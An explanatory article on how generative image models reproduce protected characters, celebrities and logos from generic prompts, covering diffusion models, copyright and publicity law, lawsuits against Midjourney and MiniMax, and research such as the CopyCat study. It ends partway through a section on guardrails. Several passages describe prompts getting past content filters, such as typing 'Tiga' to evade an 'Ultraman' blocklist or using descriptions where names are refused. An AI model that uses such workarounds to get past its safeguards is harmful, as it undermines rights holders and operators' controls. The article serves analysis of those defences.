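# How generative models separate protected characters and people from generic styles

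## What counts as a protected entity and what counts as a generic style?

Generative models produce images, video, music or text from a written prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of existing work, which include film characters, celebrities, company logos and pictures by working artists. Companies that offer the models to the public try to prevent them from reproducing some of this material. A *protected entity* is a specific character, real person, logo or named artist that a law or a company's rule puts off limits. A *generic style* is a manner, genre or type that many works share and no single owner can claim, such as film noir or watercolour. In principle, users can generate work in a generic style without reproducing a protected entity.

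The principle is hard to apply when requests become gradually more specific. Suppose one user types "a plumber", another "a video game plumber", another "a cheerful video game plumber with a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls", and the last "Mario". The first request is generic, while the last names a character Nintendo owns. Each added detail narrows the range of pictures that would satisfy the request, and almost every picture that fits the third description is of Mario, even though the user never typed his name. Image models often draw Mario for "a video game plumber" too. The boundary between generic and protected therefore depends partly on what the words describe and partly on what the picture shows.

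### From words to a picture

Most recent text-to-image models are diffusion models, a design that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made practical in 2020. The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a neural network that splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, 768 of them in early versions of Stable Diffusion. The numbers for a token depend on the words around it, so "plumber" after "video game" gets different numbers from "plumber" after "emergency". The encoder in those versions was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and captions similar numbers. Phrases that people use to caption similar pictures therefore tend to get similar numbers, even when they share no words.

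The drawing itself comes from a second network, which learns to remove noise. During training the developer takes a captioned image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $x_t$ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and training reduces the squared error $\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$. The caption improves the prediction. For example, if it contains "Mario", a reddish smear near the top of the noisy image is probably a cap.

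To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, predicts the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats this a few dozen times. Most systems also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. They make one prediction with the caption and one without it, and push the result beyond the captioned one:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

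With $w$ above 1 the picture moves towards whatever is most characteristic of the words.

Nothing in this procedure separates characters from genres. The model converts "Mario", "watercolour" and "film noir" alike into numbers that shift its noise prediction, and it uses the same weights for every prompt. Some newer systems instead build the picture piece by piece with the machinery of a language model, but they don't separate characters from genres either. A developer who wants to handle Mario differently from watercolour has to bring in the distinction from outside, and the obvious source is the law.

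### Ideas, expression and stock figures

American copyright law distinguishes an idea from its expression. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright* (1990) protects original works but, in subsection (b), excludes any idea, concept or principle in them, whatever form the work gives it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gives jurors a plainer version in its model instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), under which copyright protects only the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. For example, copyright can cover Nintendo's drawings of a plumber who has adventures, but not the idea of such a plumber.

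Judges struggled with the cases in between long before computers could generate images. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, Judge Learned Hand (1930) compared a stage comedy, *Abie's Irish Rose*, with a film about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry. He reasoned that copyright must cover more than the literal text, or a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. But anyone can describe a play in increasingly general terms, leaving out more of the incident each time, until only the theme or the title remains. Protection has to end somewhere in that series, or the playwright would own the idea. Hand wrote of where it ends, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He said a court must still draw the line, however arbitrary it looks, and he ruled for the film. The two works shared a quarrel between fathers, a marriage, grandchildren and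 a reconciliation, which he thought could no more be owned than the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

The steps from "a plumber" to "Mario" form the same kind of series in reverse, and Hand gave an example that fits it closely. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a rival might well infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch too faithfully, but anyone could use a riotous knight who disturbs the household with his drinking. An author who sketches a character faintly therefore gets little protection for it. The playwright had also submitted a chart that reduced the characters to emotions such as love, anger and despondency, to show how well they matched. Hand called the words too general to be useful, because they covered quite different conduct in the two works. He preferred the impression of a spectator who takes in each character whole. A prompt is also a short list of general words, and it is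 weak evidence for the same reason, because it may fit an unprotected character and a protected one equally well.

Copyright also does not protect the stock elements of a genre, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, roughly "scenes that have to be there". In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), a dispute over stories about the airship Hindenburg, the federal appeals court in New York would not let a writer claim German beer halls or the greetings and songs of the period, because any story set there would contain them. By that reasoning, anyone can use the trench coats, wet streets and window-blind shadows of film noir, or the tights and secret identities of superhero comics.

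### A caped hero and Batman

Characters raise a difficulty that plots do not, because they travel from work to work and change their looks on the way. Judge Sandra Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Mark Towle*, dealt with an extreme case, a car. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile as it appeared in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. He pointed out that the car had looked different over the years and had once appeared as a sort of tank. She drew a three-part test from the earlier decisions:

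- The character must generally have physical as well as conceptual qualities.
- Its traits must be consistent and clear enough that people recognise the same character wherever it appears, although its appearance may vary.
- It must be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression, which rules out stock characters.

The Batmobile passed. Its changes of shape, in her view, mattered no more than James Bond's change from swimming trunks into a tuxedo.

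By the same steps, "a caped hero" has physical qualities once somebody draws him, since he then has a body and a costume. But he isn't consistent, because nothing about him stays fixed except the cape and a habit of fighting crime. One artist's caped hero is a woman in green who flies, another's is a masked nobleman with a sword, and no reader would take them for the same person. He isn't distinctive either. Ikuta's example of a stock character is a magician in standard magician's garb, and a hero in standard hero's garb is also a stock character.

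Batman passes each step of the test. He has had a physical form since 1939, first in drawings and later through actors. Whoever plays him, he protects Gotham City from villains with the help of Robin, a utility belt and a bat-like car. In an earlier ruling that Ikuta relies on, a court found that his costume and character had evolved while keeping "unique, protectable characteristics". He is also distinctive, because no other hero is built around a bat in quite this way.

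Most of what users might type falls between these two, and two older Superman cases give some idea of the range. In *Detective Comics v. Bruns Publications* (1940), the appeals court in New York stopped the publisher of Wonderman, a bulletproof hero who wore a skin-tight costume under ordinary clothes and crushed guns in his hands. In 1983 the same court let ABC keep broadcasting *The Greatest American Hero*, about a reluctant schoolteacher who receives a caped flying suit and keeps crash-landing in it. Both heroes had several of Superman's powers, but Wonderman's publisher had also copied their particular combination and Superman's manner, while ABC had given the powers to a character with a very different personality. A list of visual attributes does not capture that kind of difference well.

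The character test establishes only whether copyright can protect a character. Whether a given picture copies that character is a separate question of "substantial similarity", which Ikuta did not need to decide because Towle admitted copying the designs. The operator of an image generator has no such admission to rely on, so each time an output shows a man in a grey cape with pointed ears on his cowl, someone has to compare the picture with Batman.

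### Faces, voices and logos

The main American protection for real people is the right of publicity, a state-law right that lets people control the commercial use of their identity, whether or not anyone has copied a work. It roughly covers *likeness*, meaning the face, voice or other features by which people recognise someone, but courts have extended it further.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a seller who deliberately imitates the distinctive voice of a widely known singer to promote a product commits a wrong under California law. Ford's advertising agency had wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager declined. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. The court added that it was not condemning every imitation of a voice in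 advertising, and the case did not concern singing in Midler's genre or singing well in a similar register.

*White v. Samsung Electronics America* (1992) involved neither a face nor a voice. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery next to a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, whose hostess was Vanna White. The same court agreed with Samsung that a robot was not her "likeness" under the California statute. But it let her sue under the broader common-law right because the details, which meant little individually, together left little doubt that the advertisement referred to her. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting when the full court declined to rehear the case, thought this a serious mistake. He argued, in substance, that a wig, a gown and a letter board go with the job of game show hostess, and that a celebrity who can forbid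 others to evoke her takes material away from everybody else. His objection has force for image generators. A prompt for "a blonde game show hostess beside a letter board" is generic on his view but a request for Vanna White on the majority's.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media* reports that The Chicks and 15 other plaintiffs joined songwriter Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, which makes a music generator, in November 2026. Their amended complaint relies on the right of publicity and an Illinois biometric privacy law, and makes no copyright claims.

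Logos fall under trademark law, which protects the signs that tell buyers who made a product. The usual test for infringement is whether buyers are likely to be confused about the source. Famous marks are also protected against dilution, which is use that blurs or tarnishes the mark even when nobody is confused. Several rights can protect one entity at once. Towle, for example, advertised his cars as Batmobiles and fitted them with bat insignia, and Judge Ikuta concluded that no reasonable juror could see any purpose in this except exploiting the fame of DC's marks. Few trademark decisions have dealt with AI outputs. In November 2025 the High Court in London found a narrow trademark infringement where early versions of Stable Diffusion had reproduced Getty Images' watermarks. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein let a dilution claim survive an early challenge, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff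 Davis v OpenAI* (2025). The claim concerned famous marks in AI output that contained none of the mark owner's content.

### Why nobody owns a style

None of these rights gives an artist ownership of a style. The usual example comes from a federal court in Illinois, which explained in *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972) that Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any other painter could still paint three women in the Cubist style, as long as the painting did not copy Picasso's. This follows from the distinction between idea and expression. It also has a practical reason, which is that styles grow by imitation. If the first Cubist painter had owned the style, everyone else in the movement would have needed permission.

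Style can count toward infringement when a picture also resembles an earlier work in other ways. Saul Steinberg drew a well-known *New Yorker* cover that shows the world as a Manhattan resident sees it, with a few detailed city blocks and then almost nothing. The poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same scheme, but looking east. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a judge in New York found infringement and treated style as one ingredient of expression. The poster had also copied particular buildings and much of the layout, so the ruling does not protect style by itself. But it suggests that a picture in an artist's style is more likely to infringe if it also borrows the artist's subject and composition, and a model may well include both when the prompt names the artist.

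Artists reply that the law developed when a human imitator had to practise for years and then made one picture at a time. A model can produce any number of pictures in a living illustrator's style, so a client who wants that style no longer has to hire the illustrator. The US Copyright Office partly agrees with them. In its 2024 report on digital replicas, it took the harm seriously but did not recommend a new right in artistic style. In its report on AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, it argued that outputs can dilute the market for an artist's works even when they resemble those works only in style. The Office thought this could weigh against a developer's claim of fair use, the defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. On that theory, the imitative picture remains lawful, but the developer could be liable for copying works to train the model.

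Judges have disagreed about the theory. Cleary Gottlieb's *The open questions in US generative AI copyright litigation* reports that Judge William Alsup, in a suit by book authors against Anthropic, held the view that the Copyright Act does not recognise competition from non-infringing outputs as market harm. In the same month, June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta* that authors could win with a market dilution argument, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought no real evidence of dilution. An agency report and one judge's opinion therefore give the artists' argument some support, but neither case produced a judgment against a developer.

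### The studios against Midjourney and MiniMax

The leading American case about AI pictures of characters is *Disney v. Midjourney*. Disney, Universal and other film companies sued Midjourney, which operates a popular image generator, in a California federal court in June 2025. Warner Bros. and DC Comics sued separately that September, and Judge John Kronstadt joined the two cases in November, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

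In their complaint, the studios place Midjourney's pictures next to the originals, according to the Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025). They argue that Midjourney is the direct infringer, even though users write the prompts, because its system makes and distributes the pictures and the company uses them to attract subscribers. They add that Midjourney already filters adult content and gore and could filter characters the same way.

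Midjourney argues that its model learned patterns and techniques as any artist does and draws each picture from scratch at a user's request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). The company says that it cannot police tens of millions of users, that it relies on copyright owners to notify it, and that the studios could have sent takedown notices. The takedown procedure shields sites such as YouTube from liability for what their users upload, but lawyers whom Bloomberg Law interviewed disagreed about whether that shield fits a company whose own system makes the picture. One of them, Robert Rosenberg, said that a company that had not collected the studios' work might be able to show a mouse, but that Midjourney's output is Mickey Mouse. Another, Randall McCarthy, objected that users may later alter what the machine gives them,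 and that nobody infringes before finishing the painting.

The comparison with gore is weaker than it looks, because gore has no owner. A gore filter needs only examples of gore, while a character filter needs a list of protected characters and a limit on how closely an image can resemble them. Hand thought nobody could fix that limit. Still, a list of a few hundred famous characters is easy to write, and Midjourney's point about the number of its users does little to explain why it could not start there.

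The court has not reached these questions. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reported in July that Midjourney had cited *Cox* in asking the judge to throw out the contributory infringement claim. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), the company argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement. The motion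 does not challenge the claim that Midjourney directly infringes.

That motion was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), and no ruling had appeared by early December. In the meantime, a magistrate judge had approved terms requiring Midjourney to hand over all the image and video data, including captions, behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model. The captions could matter a good deal, since they should show which words were paired with which characters in training. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* noted in the summer that later proceedings would address whether the pictures infringe.

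The studios have got a little further against MiniMax, a Chinese company that advertised its Hailuo AI video generator as a Hollywood studio in the user's pocket. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reports that Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss their claims in May 2026, and quotes his finding that they had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge cited *Towle* and found that dozens of the studios' characters met its standard. He also found it plausible, based on the samples in the complaint, that Hailuo readily produces infringing images. The secondary infringement claim survived because MiniMax had used the studios' characters in its own advertising, a kind of encouragement that Midjourney denies giving.

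At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling is not a finding of infringement. The studios' own lawyers supplied the samples, which cannot show what ordinary users get. According to Loeb & Loeb, the studios also allege that the outputs often contained costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt had not specified, which bears directly on the plumber examples. If this is true, the protected expression came from the model, and a check of the prompt's wording alone would have missed it.

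Another Californian ruling concerns copying during the making of an image rather than the finished image itself. Tesla had asked to use imagery from the film *Blade Runner 2049* at a promotional event, and the producer, Alcon, refused. Alcon alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk then used an AI generator to make a similar image within hours. They replied that copying a work while making a new and different image is not actionable. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the judge refused to dismiss the case because Alcon had also alleged literal copying of the film still while making the picture, and he left fair use for later. If that view prevails, a user who fed a frame of a film into a generator could face legal trouble even if the output resembles the film only in mood.

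### The Ultraman rulings in China

Chinese courts have already reached final judgments, and the best known concern Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In *SCLA v AI Company*, decided on 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court considered a website that generated pictures of Ultraman when users typed his name. The court found that the pictures infringed the right of reproduction, and that those combining Ultraman's features with new ones infringed the right of adaptation. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the operator had to adopt technical measures to stop users from generating infringing content and pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 yuan the licensee had asked for.

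As soon as the court papers arrived, the operator removed the disputed pictures and used a *blocklist*, a list of names or phrases that trigger a refusal, to block every prompt containing "Ultraman". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken, the warrior of light* (2024) reports that this did not suffice, because users could still get Ultraman pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of one character in the series. The court expected the operator to block the character as well as the name. However, Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* quotes the court's view that a young industry should carry only a "reasonable and affordable duty of care".

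In a Hangzhou case, a platform let users upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that steers a large image model towards a particular subject, and some users made LoRAs of Ultraman. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the platform displayed AI-generated pictures on its homepage under headings such as "IP Works". The court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. Hogan Lovells add that the court rejected a separate claim of unfair competition. The appeal court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024 because the platform should have known what its users were doing and had not taken effective steps against it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

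The Hangzhou court refused one of the claimant's requests, which was to have all material and data related to Ultraman deleted. According to Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI generated content and copyright infringement in China*, the court refused because some uses of the character are lawful, including study, research and private enjoyment. So the court did not treat every picture of Ultraman as forbidden, even though the character is undoubtedly protected.

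How much a platform must do to avoid liability remains unsettled. In November 2025, a district court in Shanghai held a user liable for infringing the character Medusa from the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*, but cleared the platform. Chambers attributes the difference to the platform's complaint procedure, the copyright clauses in its user agreement, and the lack of evidence that it was at fault. In these cases, the Chinese courts readily found that the characters deserved protection but disagreed about who was liable for the images.

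### A company's rule can be wider or narrower than the law

A company that runs a generator can block more than the law requires. Some companies refuse requests that name a living artist, although copyright does not protect the artist's style. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse, from the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, has been in the American public domain since January 2024, but a blocklist that includes "Mickey Mouse" blocks that version along with the later ones that Disney still owns. A name filter also blocks a good deal of parody and commentary that might be fair use, because fair use depends on what the user later does with the picture, which the filter cannot check.

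A company's rule can also protect less than the law does. The studios' complaint against Midjourney amounts to a claim that the company's rule left out characters that the law protects. A licence also lets a company restrict fewer characters, but lawfully. In December 2025 Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year licence. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, the agreement would let users of ChatGPT and the video generator Sora make pictures of certain Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. The announced agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Under such an agreement, a picture of a character that is permitted on one company's service may be infringing if it is made on a competitor's.

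The number of errors a system makes depends on which of these lines is used to judge it. *Under-blocking* means letting through an output that the rule forbids, and *over-blocking* means refusing or altering a request that the rule allows. A generator that refuses to draw the Mickey Mouse of 1928 is over-blocking if the rule is American copyright law, but the refusal is correct if the rule is the company's own ban on Mickey Mouse.

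## Why do generic words produce a particular character or person?

Some under-blocking starts with a request that no sensible rule would forbid. A user who types "a video game plumber" has not asked for Mario, but most image models draw him anyway. This is largely because Mario appears so often in training pictures with those words in their captions that he is the model's most likely output for them.

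### When one character dominates the words

Imagine a training set with the following pictures. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the effect.

| Words in the caption | Pictures with those words | Of these, pictures of Mario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| plumber | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| emergency, plumber | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| video game | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| video game, plumber | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |

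The last column is a conditional frequency, meaning the share of pictures with certain words that show Mario:

$$P(\text{Mario}\mid\text{words})=\frac{N(\text{Mario and words})}{N(\text{words})}$$

The word "plumber" mostly appears with pictures of people working under sinks, and "video game" appears with pictures of almost anything. Together they narrow the picture almost entirely to Mario, because games contain very few other plumbers. A human reader takes "a video game plumber" to cover a huge number of possible figures, most of which nobody has ever drawn, but the training set contains only the ones that somebody drew, posted and captioned.

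Training carries this imbalance into the model. The squared error described earlier is smallest when the network predicts the average noise over all the training pictures that could lie behind a noisy image with that caption:

$$\varepsilon^*(x_t,t,c)=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_t,c]$$

Generation starts from pure static, which fits every training picture about equally well, so at first the caption alone determines how much each picture counts in the model's average guess. For "video game, plumber", pictures of Mario make up 90% of that average. The early steps therefore tend to leave reddish patches where his cap would be, which make Mario an even better guess at the next step. A model that reproduced its training data in exact proportion would produce Mario nine times in ten. Models usually exaggerate the prompt's influence, which could push the real share even higher.

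No model stores a table like this one. The text encoder also gives related phrases similar numbers, so "video game plumber" could lead to Mario even if few captions contained exactly those words. A word might bring out a character because it often appears near the character's name in captions, or because its encoded form is similar to the name's. These explanations overlap, but they suggest different ways of finding the risky words.

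### The CopyCat study

Legal scholars had pointed out that a model might draw a character nobody had named, but they did not measure it. He, Huang and colleagues measured it systematically with a test suite called CopyCat in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They were particularly concerned with accidental cases, where a user's ordinary words produce a character the user may not want and could get into trouble for using.

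The team chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and the manga pirate Monkey D. Luffy. They ran most experiments on Playground v2.5, an image model that anyone can download, and others on Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and a video model, VideoFusion.

As a stand-in for a court's judgment of similarity, they used whether a viewer would recognise an existing character in the picture. They used GPT-4V to judge this. It is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text. For each picture, it returned 1 or 0 and named the character it had found. The recognition score, DETECT, is the number of the 50 characters that GPT-4V recognised. A separate score, which matters mainly for testing remedies, measured whether the picture still showed what the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse.

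Six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority on 82.5% of them. Agreement fell to 69% when the team named the character to look for, so they asked only about "any copyrighted character". An error on roughly one picture in six is tolerable for comparing methods that differ widely, but we can learn very little from a gap of one or two characters between methods.

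For each character, GPT-4 then suggested 50 keywords, which the researchers ranked in several ways. One ranking used *co-occurrence*, the number of documents that contain both the keyword and the character's name. The researchers counted these documents in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, and in three collections of ordinary text. Another ranking compared the encoded form of each keyword with that of the name. The baseline used GPT-4's own top keywords.

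Keywords ranked by co-occurrence in the LAION captions worked best in most comparisons. On Playground the results were roughly as follows:

| Prompt | Characters recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The character's name | 30 |
| 5 keywords from the LAION ranking, no name | 20 |
| A 60-word description, no name | 21 to 24, depending on the measurement |
| 50 keywords, no name | 30 |

Prompting with a character's name produced only about 30 characters, and five generic words produced two-thirds as many. Just two words, "videogame, plumber", consistently produced Mario. VideoFusion also generated recognisable characters from five LAION keywords.

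These results fit the frequency explanation, since image models learn from captions and the captions predicted the effective words better than ordinary text did. Retraining a model on altered captions would test this directly, but the researchers did not do so. The encoder also plays some part. When the team wrote 100 descriptions of each character, the descriptions whose encoded form was closest to that of the name produced about 25 characters, compared with 16 for the most distant.

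The co-occurrence count also ignores how often a keyword appears without the character. If the captions in the invented table name Mario whenever he appears, "video game" would rank far above "plumber" because it appears with him ten times as often, even though "plumber" is the better clue. GPT-4's shortlist partly corrects for this because it contains only words with some tie to the character. A ranking by conditional frequency might find even more effective keywords, but the team did not include one in its comparison.

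A small misspelling can stop a model from producing a character the user asked for by name. When the researchers replaced one random letter in each name, Playground produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters replaced it produced one. Adding unrelated words such as "dancing" made little difference as long as the name was intact. Correctly spelled generic words, however, can produce a character the user didn't want.

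The scores do not measure how often this happens to ordinary users, because the researchers started from a character and looked for words that would produce it, whereas a user starts from their own idea. A user might well type "videogame, plumber" without having a particular character in mind, but would not write a 60-word description of Batman by accident. The figure for descriptions is therefore more useful for measuring what a name filter would miss. DALL·E 3, for example, refused prompts that named characters but still produced those characters from some descriptions. *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports the same weakness in leading visual generators.

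Some requests fall between an innocent phrase and a deliberate description of a character. *AMCR* (2025), a proposal for assessing copyright risk in image models, gives the example of a plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders, and notes that methods that look for explicit names largely overlook it. A user might write that description while half remembering Mario or without thinking of him at all, and the model would probably produce the same picture either way.

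### A famous pop star

Generic words can also produce real people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the model could reliably draw public figures, sometimes in response to abstract prompts such as "a famous pop-star". In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures. OpenAI does not report how many of these images showed people the user had not named, only that this happened occasionally. In response, the company added several checks, including a filter on the finished image.

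Unlike with Mario, no single singer needs to dominate the pictures for "famous pop star". Suppose that thirty singers account for 3% of the pictures each (another invented figure). None of them is a likely result, but nine pictures in ten would still show one of the thirty. The word "famous" makes a real person more likely, because photographs of famous pop stars show real people. The model can still blend many faces into one that nobody recognises, and it presumably often did, since OpenAI saw real people only sometimes.

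Logos can appear in a similar way. OpenAI warns that some common objects are so strongly associated with a brand that a realistic scene may include the branded version.

### How many pictures does a model need?

Generic words can lead a model to draw a famous person only if it has already learned to draw that person. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the *imitation threshold*, which is the smallest number of training pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, from which a model learns to produce a recognisable imitation when the prompt gives the name.

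The most direct experiment would be to train the same model many times, with more pictures of one person each time, until the face becomes recognisable. The team estimated that this could cost about $10 million for a single person or artist. They instead compared different people within existing models whose training data was public. Someone with 50 pictures in the data stands in for a celebrity at the point when only 50 pictures of them would have been included. This works only if faces are about equally easy to learn, or at least if the differences average out.

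The researchers took 400 names from each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions mention a name show that person or that artist's work, so the researchers used a classifier to remove the wrong pictures before counting the rest.

Next they generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured how closely these resembled the training pictures, using one specialised network for faces and another for artistic styles. Finally they sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a standard statistical algorithm to find where resemblance suddenly rises. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, resemblance stays near zero for people with few training pictures and jumps at around 400.

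| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The researchers summarise the range as 200 to 700 images. Stable Diffusion 1.1 learned from 2.3 billion captioned images, so 300 images make up only about one in eight million. The estimates are not precise. When the researchers repeated the calculation on random subsets of the names, the figure of 399 varied by about 85 in either direction.

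Human judgments mostly supported the method. Fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half below the threshold and half above, and their verdicts matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. For art, the match was 95%, but only one expert took part, judging 20 artists. A trained model given extra training on people it had not seen before needed about 250 pictures of each, which is within the estimated range.

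One exception is the actress Thandiwe Newton, whom Stable Diffusion imitated fairly well although the data had only 172 pictures under that name. Another 12,177 pictures were under "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gave the two spellings nearly the same numbers. Another exception is Cacee Cobb, whom the model imitated poorly despite having 706 pictures of her, probably because she was alone in only six of them. Politicians may have lower thresholds than celebrities because they were alone in about twice as many pictures.

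Verma and colleagues suggest that their threshold could help to settle copyright and privacy claims, because a model trained on fewer pictures of someone than the threshold could not have learned to imitate them. But a count can easily miss most of the relevant pictures, as Newton's case shows. The threshold also describes a whole group, such as celebrities, and not the number of pictures needed for one particular face. An earlier version of the paper, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), distinguishes ordinary training from targeted fine-tuning, which adds a chosen subject to a finished model using very few pictures. A user with a handful of photographs and a LoRA, like those in the Hangzhou Ultraman case, therefore does not need the original training set to contain hundreds.

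The study did not include film and game characters, which may behave differently because they come in many drawn and filmed versions. Keeping studio images out of the training data would not necessarily prevent imitation. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model trained only on openly licensed photographs still draws a recognisable Spider-Man when a prompt names him.

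Every prompt in the threshold study included a name, so the study measures what a model can draw when given a name, not what it draws from generic words. A minor game hero with 500 pictures might be above the threshold, in which case the model could draw him on request. But in the invented table he would account for at most 0.05% of the pictures captioned "video game", so a user who typed those words would almost never see him. Mario is well above any plausible threshold and also dominates among game plumbers, which is why models draw him even when the prompt doesn't name him.

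### Do newer models still fall back on famous figures?

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models follow long prompts more closely, which should help a user who asks for a video game plumber with a shaved head and a yellow raincoat, because a picture with those details will look less like Mario. It doesn't help a user who types three words, because the model still fills in the rest of the picture. If the prompt describes a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, following it more closely will make the picture look more like Mario.

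*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of social stereotypes, gave four image generators neutral prompts averaging fewer than nine words. The same defaults recurred in all four, such as a male politician and a thin woman trying on a dress. When the researchers gave one generator, Qwen-Image, extra information about the stereotype and its opposite, it kept the scene but moved away from the default. So recent models still fill in unspecified details with whatever is typical, and more specific guidance can change the result. However, a default can be a general type, such as a thin woman, rather than a protected character or specific person.

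In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen systems in March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. They found recognisable protected entities in over a quarter of attempts even when the prompt contained no name. A language model had written those prompts to describe specific entities, so they resemble CopyCat's 60-word portraits more than "a video game plumber". The results show that newer systems still connect descriptions to famous figures, but not how often a casual request produces one.

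Across all prompts, with and without names, better-known entities appeared 1.7 times as often as lesser-known ones, although the systems also refused requests for them slightly more often. The frequency explanation predicts such a gap, but some of it may come from how the images were judged. A vision-language model had to recognise each entity without being told whom to expect, and its training data presumably also contained more examples of the famous ones.

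In commercial systems, the image generator may never receive the user's original words. According to OpenAI, a language model in ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed prompts for DALL·E 3. This could lead away from Mario if the added details described somebody new. But language models also learn to associate certain features with a video game plumber, and if the language model adds the moustache and the red cap, an image model that follows prompts closely will draw them.

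## At which points does a system check a request, and what can each check see?

In a commercial product, the company surrounds the image model with *guardrails*, which are checks that refuse, rewrite or block a request or its result. In October 2023, OpenAI listed refusals by the chat model, classifiers and blocklists for the prompt, rewriting of the prompt, and classifiers for the finished image as guardrails for DALL·E 3. Other large providers describe some of the same checks, though the order varies and not every product has all of them.

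Suppose a user asks for "a beagle like Snoopy on a red doghouse", and the company's rule forbids pictures of Snoopy, Charles Schulz's cartoon dog, but allows any other beagle. The word "like" is ambiguous, so the user may want Snoopy himself or a photograph of a real beagle sleeping on the roof of its doghouse, as Snoopy does. Each stage at which the system checks the request has different information for deciding which one the user wants.

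### Checks on the words

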